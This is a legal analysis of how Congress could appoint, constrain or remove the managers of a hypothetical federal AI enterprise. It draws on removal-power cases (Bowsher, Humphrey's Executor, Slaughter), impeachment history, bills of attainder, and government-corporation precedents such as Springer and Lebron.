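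Justice Blackmun's dissent was about the remedy. He thought it might well be unconstitutional for Congress to remove an executive officer, but if so, the Court should strike down the forgotten removal clause of 1921 and keep the major deficit law of 1985. Otherwise the outcome would depend on who sued first. Blackmun wrote that if the Comptroller General had challenged the clause 15 minutes before Synar filed his case, the clause would presumably have been struck down and the deficit law would have survived.

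Both houses had told the Court that they would rather lose the removal clause than the main procedure. Burger doubted that Congress would have trusted the Comptroller General with the cuts if it could not remove him, and he thought the fallback settled the matter anyway. Blackmun replied that the fallback applied only if the Court struck down the main procedure, and was not a reason to strike it down. Blackmun seems to have been right on this point. Congress can prevent the same argument over an AI statute by specifying which provision courts should strike down if the two are unconstitutional together.

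### Removal without the President's signature

The 1921 clause was a compromise. A year earlier, Congress had passed a version that let it dismiss the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but do not send to the President. Wilson vetoed the bill, objecting that Congress could neither limit the President's power of removal nor exercise that power on its own.

When the House tried to override the veto, Representative Pell asked whether the rest of the bill would survive if the Supreme Court later agreed with Wilson. "Certainly," Representative Blanton replied. The override failed, and Congress then switched to a joint resolution. White took this as a deliberate choice to give the President a part in any removal. He also pointed out an error in Burger's use of a quotation from a member of Congress, who had said the clause would give Congress "absolute control of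 the man's destiny in office". The member said this while the bill still provided for a concurrent resolution.

Congress went back to the concurrent resolution in 1933, when it created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The statute lets the two houses remove any director at any time, for any reason, without the President's approval. Congress has never used this power, but the clause led to a lawsuit.

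In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, who had publicly accused his two fellow directors of dishonesty and then refused to give Roosevelt evidence for the charge. Morgan argued in court that the statute left his removal to Congress. In Morgan v. TVA (1940), a federal appeals court described the TVA as predominantly an administrative arm of the executive branch and held that the statute had not taken away the President's power to dismiss a director. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

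*Morgan* is a close precedent for an AI enterprise because the TVA also runs expensive machinery and sells what it produces. In that case, the President could still dismiss the managers even though the statute let Congress dismiss them too. The TVA clause that lets Congress do this by concurrent resolution would now be very hard to defend if Congress ever used it. Under *Bowsher*, Congress cannot use even a joint resolution to dismiss someone who executes the law, and a concurrent resolution also skips the procedure that the Constitution requires for making law.

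### How for-cause protection fell

Until 2026 Congress could instead leave dismissal to the President but allow it only for certain reasons, such as neglect of duty. This for-cause protection rested on Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC who opposed his policies, without giving a reason that the statute recognized. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, saying that the commission's work was not really executive but "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", because the commission assisted Congress and the courts.

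*Bowsher* did not overturn that ruling. The deficit law's defenders had warned that a decision against them would endanger the independent agencies, but Burger wrote that they were "wide of the mark". Those agencies' statutes either limited the President's power to remove officials or did not mention removal, and none gave Congress a role in it.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A trial judge followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ruled for Slaughter, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 29, 2026.

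Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that because the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, officials who help the President use it exercise the President's authority, not their own. He concluded that the President must be able to dismiss them at will. On that view the FTC was an easy case, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Roberts wrote.

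Roberts gave several reasons for not keeping the old precedent. He thought its reasoning had been poor from the start, because prosecuting companies is executive work even if a court calls it "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". Later cases had abandoned most of the precedent, and lower courts could not agree on which agencies it still covered. Congress had relied on it, but Roberts said that no branch can acquire another's power by using it for a long time.

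He also questioned whether "independent" agencies are independent at all, arguing that shielding an agency from the President tends to make it more dependent on Congress. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and was among the dissenters. The head of an AI enterprise who was shielded from the President would still need money from the appropriations committees, and so might listen more carefully to their leaders. Some members of Congress would welcome that, but politics would still affect how the enterprise was run.

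### What became of Bowsher

Roberts cited *Bowsher* mainly for Burger's definition of executing the law. In 1986 the Court used that definition to bar an agent of Congress from doing executive work. In 2026 Roberts used it to show that the FTC's members were doing executive work and therefore had to answer to the President. The job of heading a federal AI enterprise would also meet the definition, since it would consist largely of interpreting and carrying out a statute about AI. Congress therefore could not dismiss the head under *Bowsher*, or stop the President from doing so under *Slaughter*.

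Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought the majority had merged two different questions. She read *Myers* and *Bowsher* as preventing Congress from taking a share of the removal power for itself. A for-cause rule gives Congress no such share, because the President still decides whom to dismiss. Roberts answered that the two questions are "one and the same". He reasoned that if the Constitution gives the removal power to the President, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon.

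Sotomayor replied that the Constitution mentions pardons but not a presidential power of removal. She also went back to the bill of 1789. The House had argued about whether the President needed the Senate's consent to remove the Secretary, and it settled on a clause about who would keep the department's records if the President removed him. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the reasons for a removal. She wrote that even most scholars who favor a strong presidency accept that the First Congress left this question open.

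The dissent's account of what Congress decided in 1789 seems stronger than the majority's, and the Court had already drawn Sotomayor's distinction in *Bowsher*. But the majority has six votes, so anyone drafting an AI statute in 2027 has to plan around its rule.

### Whom the voters can blame

Roberts defended the rule partly with an argument Hamilton had made about nominations, that voters know whom to credit or blame when one person is in charge.

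Suppose a federal AI enterprise releases a model, and criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. If the President could have dismissed the enterprise's head at any time, voters can fairly blame the President for choosing that person and for not stepping in. If the law allowed dismissal only for cause, the President could claim to have had no power to step in, and the head would never face an election.

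Sotomayor accepted that responsibility matters but said the Constitution also allows for other values, such as stability and impartial administration. She also thought Roberts had exaggerated how independent the FTC was. The President picks its chair, influences its budget and could always dismiss a member who neglected the job. Its priorities had also changed with each new administration. She quoted Justice Joseph Story, who warned in 1833 that an unchecked power of removal could make officials "the mere tools and creatures of the president". Her dissent opens with examples of work that Congress has kept at some distance from party politics, starting with the management of nuclear energy.

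Story's warning fits an AI enterprise better than it fits most agencies. Roberts's argument depends on voters being able to see what went wrong and do something about it. But much of the enterprise's most sensitive work would be secret, and a President in a second term cannot run again. If the enterprise's head refused to let the White House use a model to monitor the President's political opponents, the President could dismiss the head, and the public might never learn why.

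For-cause protection would have helped in that case, but it protects a reckless manager as well as a principled one, a weakness the dissent does not discuss. A manager who had read all the test results and sincerely believed that a dangerous model was safe might not be guilty of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The President would then have to choose between leaving that person in place and fighting a lawsuit during an emergency.

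### What Slaughter leaves open

Roberts did not try to define the outer limits of executive power. He noted that Congress has chartered organizations with no governmental power at all, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. He also left room for functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally handled. On the same day, the Court upheld protection from dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Roberts did not decide whether judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. Justice Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion.

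These exceptions would do little to help an AI agency, because it would have governmental power and no similar institution existed in the early republic.

The more useful gap concerns the people below the head. In *Slaughter's Silence*, law professor Bednar (2026) observed that Roberts kept referring to the President's "subordinates", which could cover a border patrol agent as well as a commissioner. Bednar thinks the decision is best read as covering only principal officers. The case was about whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which concerned principal officers, and Justice Gorsuch described the holding that way in his concurrence.

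In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by department heads, and Taft acknowledged that rule in *Myers*. The majority in *Slaughter* neither cited *Perkins* nor overruled it. But the government had argued for a power to dismiss every employee of the executive branch, and Bednar expects the Trump administration to exploit the opinion's loose wording. The Congressional Research Service also treats the law on dismissing inferior officers as unsettled, including whether the President could personally dismiss one whom a department head had appointed.

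Congress could therefore try to protect the enterprise's chief of safety testing by letting a department head appoint that person but dismiss them only for cause. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had described the exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A chief who ran evaluations and reported the results would have a reasonable claim to fit that description. The claim would be much weaker if the chief could stop any training run, because that decision can involve a great deal of policy.

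Even a valid protection against dismissal would mainly help the tester to keep reporting honestly. The President could not easily dismiss the tester for reporting that a model was dangerous, but the head of the enterprise could read the report and release the model anyway. If the head refused to release it, the President could appoint a new head with the Senate's consent.

### Clauses a drafter might try

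The table assumes that the enterprise is an agency and that its head is a principal officer.

| Clause in the AI statute | Would it hold up? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| The President needs the Senate's consent to dismiss the head | No | *Myers* |
| Congress may dismiss the head by concurrent resolution | No | *Bowsher* |
| Congress may dismiss the head by joint resolution, for listed causes | No | *Bowsher* |
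| The President may dismiss the head only for listed causes | Almost certainly not | *Slaughter* |
| The head serves a five-year term | Yes, but the President may end it early | *Slaughter* |
| A department head may dismiss the chief tester only for cause | Unsettled | *Perkins* |

A fixed term gives the Senate some influence even if the President can end the term early. In 1789 Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". He wanted the official to depend both on the President, who could remove him, and on the Senate, which would have to consent to his reappointment. The head of an AI enterprise who hoped for a second term would have the same reason to keep the Senate's support.

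Congress could also give a board seat to someone whose main job the President cannot take away. The First Congress put the Chief Justice and the Vice President on a commission that managed the national debt, and Sotomayor cited this as an early example of independence. An AI statute might similarly give a seat to a governor of the Federal Reserve. But Roberts thought the President could have removed both men from the commission, though not from their other offices. Sotomayor found no evidence that any President did so, and she pointed out that the seats would have stayed empty if one had. An empty seat could have some effect under a rule like the five-vote one, but the member's place on the board would not be secure.

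The greater danger is giving the head sweeping powers on the assumption that for-cause protection will hold. When the Court has found such a protection invalid, it has usually struck that clause and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did the same here, the enterprise would keep all its powers, and the President would gain control of the person who uses them.

Justice Gorsuch's concurrence describes a "ratchet effect" that would make this hard for Congress to reverse. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority if the President agrees, but taking it back requires either the signature of a President who now holds that power or two-thirds of both houses. Congress has not yet given a federal AI enterprise any powers, so it can still avoid the problem by granting only those it would trust to an official whom the President can dismiss.

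If Congress wanted for-cause protection anyway, it could borrow the fallback from the deficit law. The statute could provide that if a court strikes down the protection, the head loses the power to publish model weights until Congress passes a new law. The powers to guard the weights, halt a training run and pay the staff would continue. This fallback would be much narrower than the airport law's drop-dead clause.

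In *Bowsher*, the U.S. Supreme Court followed the deficit law's fallback as written. Nobody has tested a fallback that depends on for-cause protection, and a President might call it a penalty for using a constitutional power. Congress could answer that it never had to authorize anyone to publish the weights, and did so only on the condition stated in the law.

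## What lawful ways does Congress have to force a manager out?

Impeachment is the only way Congress can dismiss a manager outright, and the Senate has never convicted an executive official. Congress can also abolish or redesign the manager's office, let a term or a legal power expire, or make the President want someone else in the job. It probably cannot single out a manager and cut off their pay. If Congress wants a route that needs no later vote, it has to write it into the statute before it knows who the manager will be.

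### Why bad management is not enough for impeachment

The Constitutional Convention chose the grounds for impeachment on September 8, 1787. The draft before it covered only the President, and only treason and bribery. According to Madison's notes, in Teaching American History's *CC Day 82*, George Mason of Virginia objected that treason would not cover many great offenses. He said that Warren Hastings, a colonial governor whom the House of Commons had just impeached, was not guilty of treason. Mason added that a broad impeachment power was more necessary because the Constitution would forbid bills of attainder, which Parliament had used to punish people directly.

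Mason proposed adding "maladministration", which was already a ground for impeachment in six states, according to Smithsonian Magazine. After Madison objected that the word was too vague, Mason replaced it with "other high crimes and misdemeanors", and the delegates approved the change by eight states to three.

Gouverneur Morris argued against making maladministration a ground for impeachment by saying that an election every four years would prevent it. That argument does not apply to an AI enterprise, because nobody elects the head of an agency. The delegates extended the impeachment clause to "other civil officers" later that day, and Madison recorded no discussion of whether the same grounds suited them. The English jurist William Blackstone had called maladministration by high officers the "first and principal" high misdemeanor, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 117*.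 So "high Crimes and Misdemeanors" may cover some very bad management, though probably not an honest mistake.

The House can impeach without alleging a crime. *Impeachment and the Constitution* (Cole and Garvey, 2023) gives several examples of judges who were removed for other misconduct, including John Pickering, who had appeared on the bench drunk. Cole and Garvey write that Congress has treated abuse of office and serious violations of the public trust as sufficient, and that courts are unlikely to overturn its choices. A manager who knowingly released a model without a legally required test could therefore face impeachment even if the statute set no criminal penalty.

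### Three Cabinet secretaries

An impeached official can keep working until the Senate convicts (ABC News, *Impeachment isn't only for presidents*, 2026). Conviction removes the official, and the Senate can then vote to bar that person from future federal office. A simple majority has been enough for this in the past. Without that vote, the President could nominate the same person again.

By the end of 2023 the House had impeached twenty people, according to Cole and Garvey. The Senate convicted eight of them, all judges. Only one of the twenty was an executive official below the President.

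That official was William Belknap, President Grant's secretary of war, who earned $8,000 a year. A House committee found that he had received more than $20,000 from a scheme involving an army trading post, according to the U.S. Senate's *War Secretary's Impeachment Trial*. Belknap resigned on March 2, 1876, minutes before the House was due to vote on impeaching him, but the House impeached him anyway, without a dissenting vote.

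The Senate decided by 37 votes to 29 that it could still try Belknap after he resigned, according to a commentary hosted by the Cato Institute. It heard more than 40 witnesses and on August 1 voted 35 to 25 for conviction, five votes short of two-thirds. All the senators accepted that Belknap had taken the money, according to Emerging Civil War's *The William Belknap Impeachment* (2021), but 23 of those who acquitted him thought the Senate could not try someone who had already resigned. Although the Senate did not convict him, the threat of impeachment had ended his career months earlier.

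The House impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's secretary of homeland security, in February 2024 by 214 votes to 213, three months after a member introduced the resolution, according to The Lobby News' *H.Res. 863*. He did not resign. The first article of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 863* (2024) accused him of "willful and systemic refusal to comply with the law" on immigration, and the second accused him of a breach of trust for saying that the border was secure.

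Senators took their oaths as jurors on April 17 and dismissed both articles against Mayorkas the same day without hearing evidence. They voted 51–48 that the first article did not allege a high crime or misdemeanor, according to the Congressional Record's *Trial of Alejandro Nicholas Mayorkas, Secretary of Homeland Security* (2024). Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican whose objection had just blocked a Democratic offer of limited debate, complained that the Senate had never before dismissed charges against an official who was alive and had not resigned. The vote on the second article was 51–49, according to The Journal's *Senate dismisses two articles of impeachment against Mayorkas* (2024).

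Votes that closely follow party lines are weak evidence of what the Constitution means, but these votes show that a bare majority of senators can end a trial before it starts. They also matter for an AI enterprise because the charge against a manager who ignored a testing law would resemble the first Mayorkas article. It would be a stronger charge, though, because it is easier to establish whether a required test took place than whether a department faithfully enforced a whole body of immigration law.

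The most recent attempt was against Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, forced a House vote on eight articles of impeachment about unauthorized military action in Iran, Venezuela and Yemen. On November 10, 2026, the House voted 211–204 to block them, according to *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in 2027* (Popli, 2026). It did so by sending the articles to its Judiciary Committee. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral, and 11 Democrats did not vote, according to The Dispute Index's *Pete Hegseth impeachment proposals* (2026).

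Democrats will soon be able to impeach Hegseth without Republican help, but they cannot convict him without it. Conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no party has held 67 seats there since the 1960s. According to Justia's *Persons Subject to Impeachment*, Madison told the First Congress that impeachment was meant to remove a bad officer whom the President was sheltering, "even against the will of the President". In practice, this requires many of the President's Senate allies to vote against the President's wishes.

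### Is the head of an AI enterprise a "civil officer"?

The Constitution allows Congress to impeach "all civil Officers of the United States". Cole and Garvey conclude that this phrase appears to include every principal officer and exclude ordinary employees. Congress could therefore impeach the head of an AI agency, but not an engineer who worked there.

Congress's power to impeach is less clear for the chief executive of an ordinary company in which the government holds the controlling shares. Congress could impeach that person only if the job counted as a federal office, which depends on how the law treats the company. A House committee once concluded that a commissioner of the District of Columbia was not a civil officer because he was a municipal official, not a federal one. The company's lawyers might similarly argue that its chief executive is a corporate official. If they were right,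 the House would instead have to impeach whoever voted the government's shares.

It is also unclear whether Congress can impeach inferior officers. Justice Joseph Story thought that impeachment reached officers "in the highest or in the lowest departments", but at North Carolina's ratifying convention Archibald Maclaine called it "the most horrid ignorance" to suppose that every minor officer could face impeachment for petty offenses. The House has never impeached an executive official below the Cabinet, so nobody knows whether it could impeach the enterprise's chief of safety testing. The House and then the Senate would decide, and a court might decline to review their decision. A serving general appointed to the top job may not be impeachable either, because Story read "civil" in the impeachment clause as excluding the military.

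### Abolishing the office

Congress creates federal offices by statute and can abolish them the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* appears to leave Congress free to abolish agencies, reorganize them or divide their powers among other agencies. Abolishing an office removes its holder without Congress having to accuse that person of wrongdoing.

Congress has even abolished the offices of judges with life tenure. In 1802 Thomas Jefferson's allies repealed a law from the previous year, eliminating sixteen judgeships that John Adams had just filled. The Supreme Court let the repeal stand in Stuart v. Laird (1803), but avoided deciding whether the judges had a right to their seats.

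Abolishing an office becomes legally questionable when Congress immediately recreates it. In 1973 Congress passed a bill to abolish the posts of director and deputy director of the White House budget office and recreate them subject to Senate confirmation. Roy Ash, the director, would have had to win the Senate's approval or leave. President Nixon vetoed the bill. He accepted that Congress could abolish an office, but objected that this bill was a way around the President's power of removal. Congress failed to override the veto, and in 1974 it instead required confirmation only for future directors.

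No court ruled on the 1973 bill, but Nixon's distinction seems right, and it fits the later decision in *Bowsher*. A judge would probably compare the old job with the new one. If Congress replaced the single head of an AI enterprise with a five-member board and moved release decisions to a separate agency, that would be a real change, and the law would probably survive even if many members also wanted the head gone. But if Congress merely renamed the director "administrator" and demanded a new nomination within 30 days, a court would very likely treat that as a dismissal.

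The President can veto even a real reorganization and, if it becomes law anyway, can nominate the same person to the new post, though the Senate would get to vote on that nomination. The statute would also have to put someone in charge of the model weights on the day the old office closed.

### Cutting off a named official's pay

In February 1943 Martin Dies, who chaired the House committee on "un-American activities", attacked 39 government employees by name and urged Congress to stop paying them. Some members called the idea "legislative lynching", so the House had a subcommittee investigate first. It met in secret, excluded lawyers and wrote its own definition of "subversive activity". It found that Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. fitted that definition.

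The House then added a rider, a provision attached to a bill that has to pass, to a wartime spending bill. The rider barred the government from paying the three men after November 15, except for jury duty or military service, unless the President reappointed them with the Senate's consent. The Senate voted 69–0 against a version of the bill that included the rider, but the House would not approve the money without it, and the Senate gave in. President Roosevelt signed the bill, called the rider unconstitutional and did not reappoint the men. Their agencies kept them at work for a while without pay, and they sued for their wages.

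The men won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Lovett* (1946). Justice Black held that the rider was a bill of attainder because it punished named people without a trial in court. The lawyer for Congress argued that the rider was only a spending decision, which the courts could not review. Black concluded from the rider's history that its purpose was to keep the three men out of government service permanently. He considered this a severe punishment, which Congress otherwise reserved for crimes such as treason and bribery.

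Justice Frankfurter, joined by Justice Reed, agreed that the government owed the men their wages but thought Black had stretched the term "bill of attainder". The rider declared nobody guilty. The Senate had repeatedly rejected it and the President had said he wanted to keep the men, so Frankfurter thought it odd to treat the law as a legislative verdict of guilt. He had a fair point about the history of attainder, but the majority's reading is the law.

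A rider forbidding any salary for the named director of an AI enterprise would look much like the one in *Lovett*. Leaving out the name would not solve the problem, because the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Brown* (1965) treated a description of the people concerned the same way as a list of names. Congress could try to distinguish *Lovett* by stopping the director's pay for this one job without barring other federal work. Not every law aimed at one person is a bill of attainder, and the Court later upheld a law about former President Nixon's records (Lewis 2022, *United States v. Lovett*).

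That narrower rider would probably still fail, on the ground that Congress was taking over the President's power to remove officials. Lovett and the others also made this argument, but the Court said it did not need to decide it. The argument is much stronger after *Bowsher* and *Slaughter* than it was in 1946. Congress would do better to deny money for untested releases, whoever the director is, because that restricts an activity without punishing anyone.

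An unlawful rider can still do damage. The men in *Lovett* waited just over two and a half years after the rider took effect for a final ruling, which won them back pay. Few civil servants could afford to work unpaid for that long, though a director who had made a fortune at a private AI company might easily do so.

### Letting the job run out

Congress normally has to act to force a manager out, but a fixed term ends that person's service unless the President acts to keep them. Directors of the FBI serve a single ten-year term. When President Obama wanted to keep Robert Mueller past 2011, he had to ask Congress for a special law adding two years, and the Senate had to confirm Mueller again. The ten-year term did not protect Mueller's successor, James Comey, whom President Trump dismissed less than four years into it.

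A ten-year term would be far too long for an AI enterprise that releases a new model every few months. A term of two or three years would give the Senate more frequent chances to refuse a manager, though it might put off good candidates and make managers think too much about their next confirmation. The statute would need to prohibit a manager whose term has ended from staying on until a successor arrives. Otherwise a President could keep the manager in place by nominating nobody. It should also prevent the President from bringing the manager back as an acting official.

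Congress has to set the term before the manager takes office. If it shortened a sitting director's term from four years to one, the law would face the same objection as the 1973 bill.

Congress can also make a power expire. The law that created independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expired in 1999 because Congress did not renew it, although counsels already at work could finish their cases. An AI statute might similarly provide that the manager's power to release new models ends after three years unless Congress passes a new law. The manager would still hold the office after the power expired, but would have much less reason to want it. Either house could let the power lapse by doing nothing, and the President would have no bill to veto.

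The law has to end the power itself. If only the authorization for funding expires, Congress can keep the enterprise running by appropriating money anyway, as it often does for other agencies. The powers to guard the weights and withdraw a dangerous model should stay in force, because a Congress that has to choose between renewing everything and shutting down security will nearly always renew everything. Letting a power expire also punishes a good manager along with a bad one, so it is a clumsy response to one person's misconduct.

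### Making the manager too costly to keep

The quickest route for Congress is often to persuade the President to dismiss the manager, which a President can do in a day. Committees can hold hearings and question the manager in public. Either house can pass a resolution of censure, which expresses disapproval but has no legal effect. The Senate can refuse to confirm the President's other nominees until the manager leaves. None of these steps requires the President's signature.

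The day before the House voted on his articles, Massie thought there was a "high probability" that Hegseth would resign before Democrats could hold hearings (Carter 2026, *Massie sees 'high probability' Hegseth resigns before Democratic hearings*). Hegseth had called the articles a sham, and Trump had praised his work. Whether this kind of pressure works depends on how much bad publicity the President will tolerate, which varies widely.

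Withholding confirmations can also backfire. A President who expects senators to reject every successor may prefer keeping an unpopular manager to having an empty office or an acting head. Massie had urged Trump to replace Hegseth "while he can still get the replacements confirmed in the Senate", according to *Pete Hegseth First, Todd Blanche Next?* (Backus, 2026). Senators who want a manager gone should therefore say whom they would confirm instead.

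### A director who skipped the test

Suppose that before any frontier model is released, the law requires an outside laboratory to test whether it could help someone develop biological weapons. Two years into a four-year term, with a competitor about to release a similar model, the director of the AI enterprise relies on a favorable internal report, skips the outside test and puts a new model on sale. The President is pleased with the result and refuses to dismiss the director.

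The times below are rough estimates, based on the cases above where there are any.

| Route | Votes | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impeachment | House majority, then two-thirds of senators present | About five months | The President's party can block conviction |
| Abolishing or splitting the office | Both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house | Several months or more | The President would probably veto it |
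| Stopping the director's pay | The same | Until the next spending bill, then perhaps years in court | Probably unconstitutional |
| End of the term | None | Two years | The director stays until then |
| Expiry of the release power | None, if either house refuses to renew it | Whatever date the law sets | The director keeps the office |
| Hearings | Usually a committee chair's decision | Weeks | The President can ignore them |
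| Censure | Majority of one house | Days or weeks | No legal effect |
| Refusing other nominees | Enough senators to defeat each one | Starts at once | Other agencies lose their leaders too |

The case for impeachment would be unusually simple, since the House would need only the statute, the release date and evidence that the director knew of the rule. But the process could still last until August, and by then the enterprise could have released another model. Belknap's trial ended five months after the House impeached him, and the Mayorkas case took five months from the first resolution to dismissal.

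Congress would do best to start with a hearing in the first weeks, questioning the director and the enterprise's own testers under oath, while Senate leaders promise a prompt vote on an acceptable successor. It could prepare articles of impeachment at the same time, because the threat may lead the director to resign even if the Senate lacks the votes to convict. If the President still supported the director, the director would most likely stay until the term expired, two years after the release.

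## Do the limits loosen if the enterprise is a corporation?

Incorporating a federal AI enterprise would not let Congress choose its managers. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that voting a government's shares to elect company directors is executive work, and it relied on that ruling in the 1991 airport case. A corporate form might weaken the President's control over the managers, at least if the company only sold a product and had no power over anyone. But private shareholders or the company's directors would gain whatever control the President lost.

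### The coal company and the bank

In 1916 and 1917 the legislature of the Philippines, then an American territory, created a national bank and a coal company. The Philippine government acquired nearly all of the coal company's stock and 97,332 of the bank's 100,000 shares. At first the Governor-General, who headed the executive branch, voted the bank's shares alone. The legislature later gave that vote to a Board of Control made up of the Governor-General, the President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. A committee of the same three people voted the coal company's shares. On both bodies, the two legislative leaders could together outvote the Governor-General.

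The legislature made similar arrangements for petroleum, cement, iron and development companies. The U.S. Solicitor General suspected a plan to put the territory's stock companies under the control of its legislative leaders.

The Governor-General considered the arrangement unlawful and took no part in electing directors. The two leaders elected them without him, and the islands' government sued to remove them. The coal case, *Government of the Philippine Islands v. Springer*, was against three directors, Milton Springer, Dalmacio Costas and Anselmo Hilario (Malcolm, 1927). The Philippine Supreme Court ordered the directors of both companies out. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld those orders in *Springer v. Government of the Philippine Islands* (1928), in an opinion by Justice Sutherland.

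Sutherland reasoned that a legislature may make laws but not enforce them or appoint the people who do. Electing company directors was neither lawmaking nor judging, so he concluded that it must be executive.

Sutherland thought the limits applied even assuming that a government voting its shares acts only as an owner, like any other investor. A government still acts as a government when it manages its property, he reasoned, and a legislature must deal with that property "by making rules, and not by executing them". Congress could therefore forbid the sale of the government's shares in an AI company, or require whoever votes them to oppose any plan to publish model weights. But it could not have the Speaker decide how to vote at each shareholder meeting.

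Sutherland also declined to decide whether the committee members were public officers in the strict sense, because it was enough that they were public agents doing executive work. A drafter therefore could not defend a committee of legislators by arguing that casting a few votes a year is too small a job to be an office.

### Holmes's dissent and the limits of the case

Justice Holmes, joined by Justice Brandeis, did not believe that government could be divided into "watertight compartments". Courts make rules when they decide hard cases, and Congress had long let executive agencies make rules too. Holmes thought the power to vote these shares belonged to an "indiscriminate residue" of matters that the legislature could arrange as it liked, not to the government's executive work. He thought the legislature could have let private people hold the stock, and he noted that Congress had put its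 own members on the Smithsonian's board.

Holmes found a weakness in Sutherland's argument. A task does not become executive just because it is neither legislative nor judicial, and private trustees can vote shares. But that does not mean legislators may vote them. The majority also had a fair answer about the Smithsonian. Congress had created only a few such bodies, and none issued stock. Where the government owned or controlled a stock company, Congress generally had an executive official vote the shares, and it had never given that job to its own members.

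The more serious limit on *Springer* is that the Court was interpreting the Philippine Organic Act, the 1916 statute that served as the islands' constitution and expressly placed all executive functions under the Governor-General. The U.S. Constitution has no equally explicit sentence, so a defender of congressional voting rights could call *Springer* a ruling about one territory's law. That argument would probably fail, because Sutherland described the separation of powers as a rule inherent in American constitutions generally, and the Court later applied *Springer* to Congress itself.

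The opinion leaves Congress a lawful way to decide who votes the shares. Sutherland said the case might have been different if the legislature had given the extra duty to someone the executive had appointed. An AI statute could give the vote to the Treasury Secretary or to a new Senate-confirmed trustee.

### When a company is part of the government

*Springer* settles who may vote the government's shares, but not whether the Constitution also binds the company, including its directors and chief executive.

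The artist Michael Lebron arranged to show a work on a huge display in New York's Penn Station, which belonged to the passenger railroad Amtrak. The work attacked the Coors brewing family for supporting right-wing causes. Amtrak refused to show it because it was political, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Amtrak pointed to its founding statute, which declared that it was not a government agency.

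Justice Scalia wrote for eight justices in Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995). He held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if it meets three conditions:

- The government created it by a special law.
- It exists to further governmental objectives.
- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three. Congress could decide whether Amtrak counted as an agency under ordinary statutes, but it could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution by calling it private. Otherwise, Scalia wrote, a state could bring back segregated trains by running them through a company like Amtrak.

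*Lebron* was about individual rights, but the Court applied similar reasoning to the structure of government in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to write performance standards for passenger trains together. Freight railroads, which owned most of the track and could be investigated if the trains ran late, argued that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, concluded from how Amtrak worked in practice that it was governmental. The government owned most of its stock, the President had chosen eight of its nine directors, Congress had set its goals in detail, and Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in subsidies.

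Winning that argument created other problems for Amtrak. Justice Alito pointed out that people who use regulatory power for the government must be appointed as the Appointments Clause requires, and he doubted that Amtrak's president had been, because the other directors had chosen him. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the standards, holding that Congress had denied the freight railroads due process by letting a company with its own commercial interests regulate its competitors. A federal AI enterprise that wrote safety standards for OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same objection.

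The limits on Congress's power to restrict dismissals also apply when a corporation is part of the government. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a private nonprofit corporation and had the Securities and Exchange Commission appoint its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case challenging the board, both sides accepted that it was part of the government under *Lebron*. The Court treated its members as officers and struck down their unusually strong protection from dismissal.

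### Full ownership, half ownership and a small stake

No court has applied *Lebron* to an AI company. These are the likely results.

| The government's stake | Is the company part of the government? | May legislators vote the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| All of a company that Congress chartered | Yes | No |
| All of an existing company | Probably, if the control is permanent | No |
| Half of an existing company | Unsettled | No |
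| 5 percent, held passively | No | No |

If Congress chartered an AI corporation, kept all its shares and let the President appoint its directors, the company would be part of the government for constitutional purposes, as Amtrak is. Its directors would almost certainly be officers of the United States, so incorporation would not change who could hire and fire the managers.

The law is less clear if the government buys an existing company, because no special law created it. In *Lebron*, Scalia contrasted Amtrak with a private company whose stock the government holds temporarily. A federal appeals court relied on that difference in 2017 when it held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was still private. The government had controlled Fannie Mae since the 2008 financial crisis, but the court reasoned that the control was not permanent. If the government seized an AI developer in an emergency,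 the company might argue for years that it was still private for the same reason. Congress could probably end that argument with a statute that made the control permanent and gave the company a public purpose.

The President could not easily set up the enterprise as a corporation without Congress. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, a federal agency needs specific authority from Congress before it creates or acquires a corporation to act as an agency.

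**Half ownership.** The commission in Senator Sanders' bill would normally fill half the board seats at companies that private founders started. That is not a majority, so on a literal reading of *Lebron*, the companies would stay private. But under the voting rules common at American companies, a shareholder with half the votes can fill every seat if a few other shareholders don't vote. A court that looked at practical control, as Kennedy did in the railroad case, might then decide that the government was running the company.

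The answer would matter a great deal to the companies' executives but less to Congress, which could not put legislators on the commission either way.

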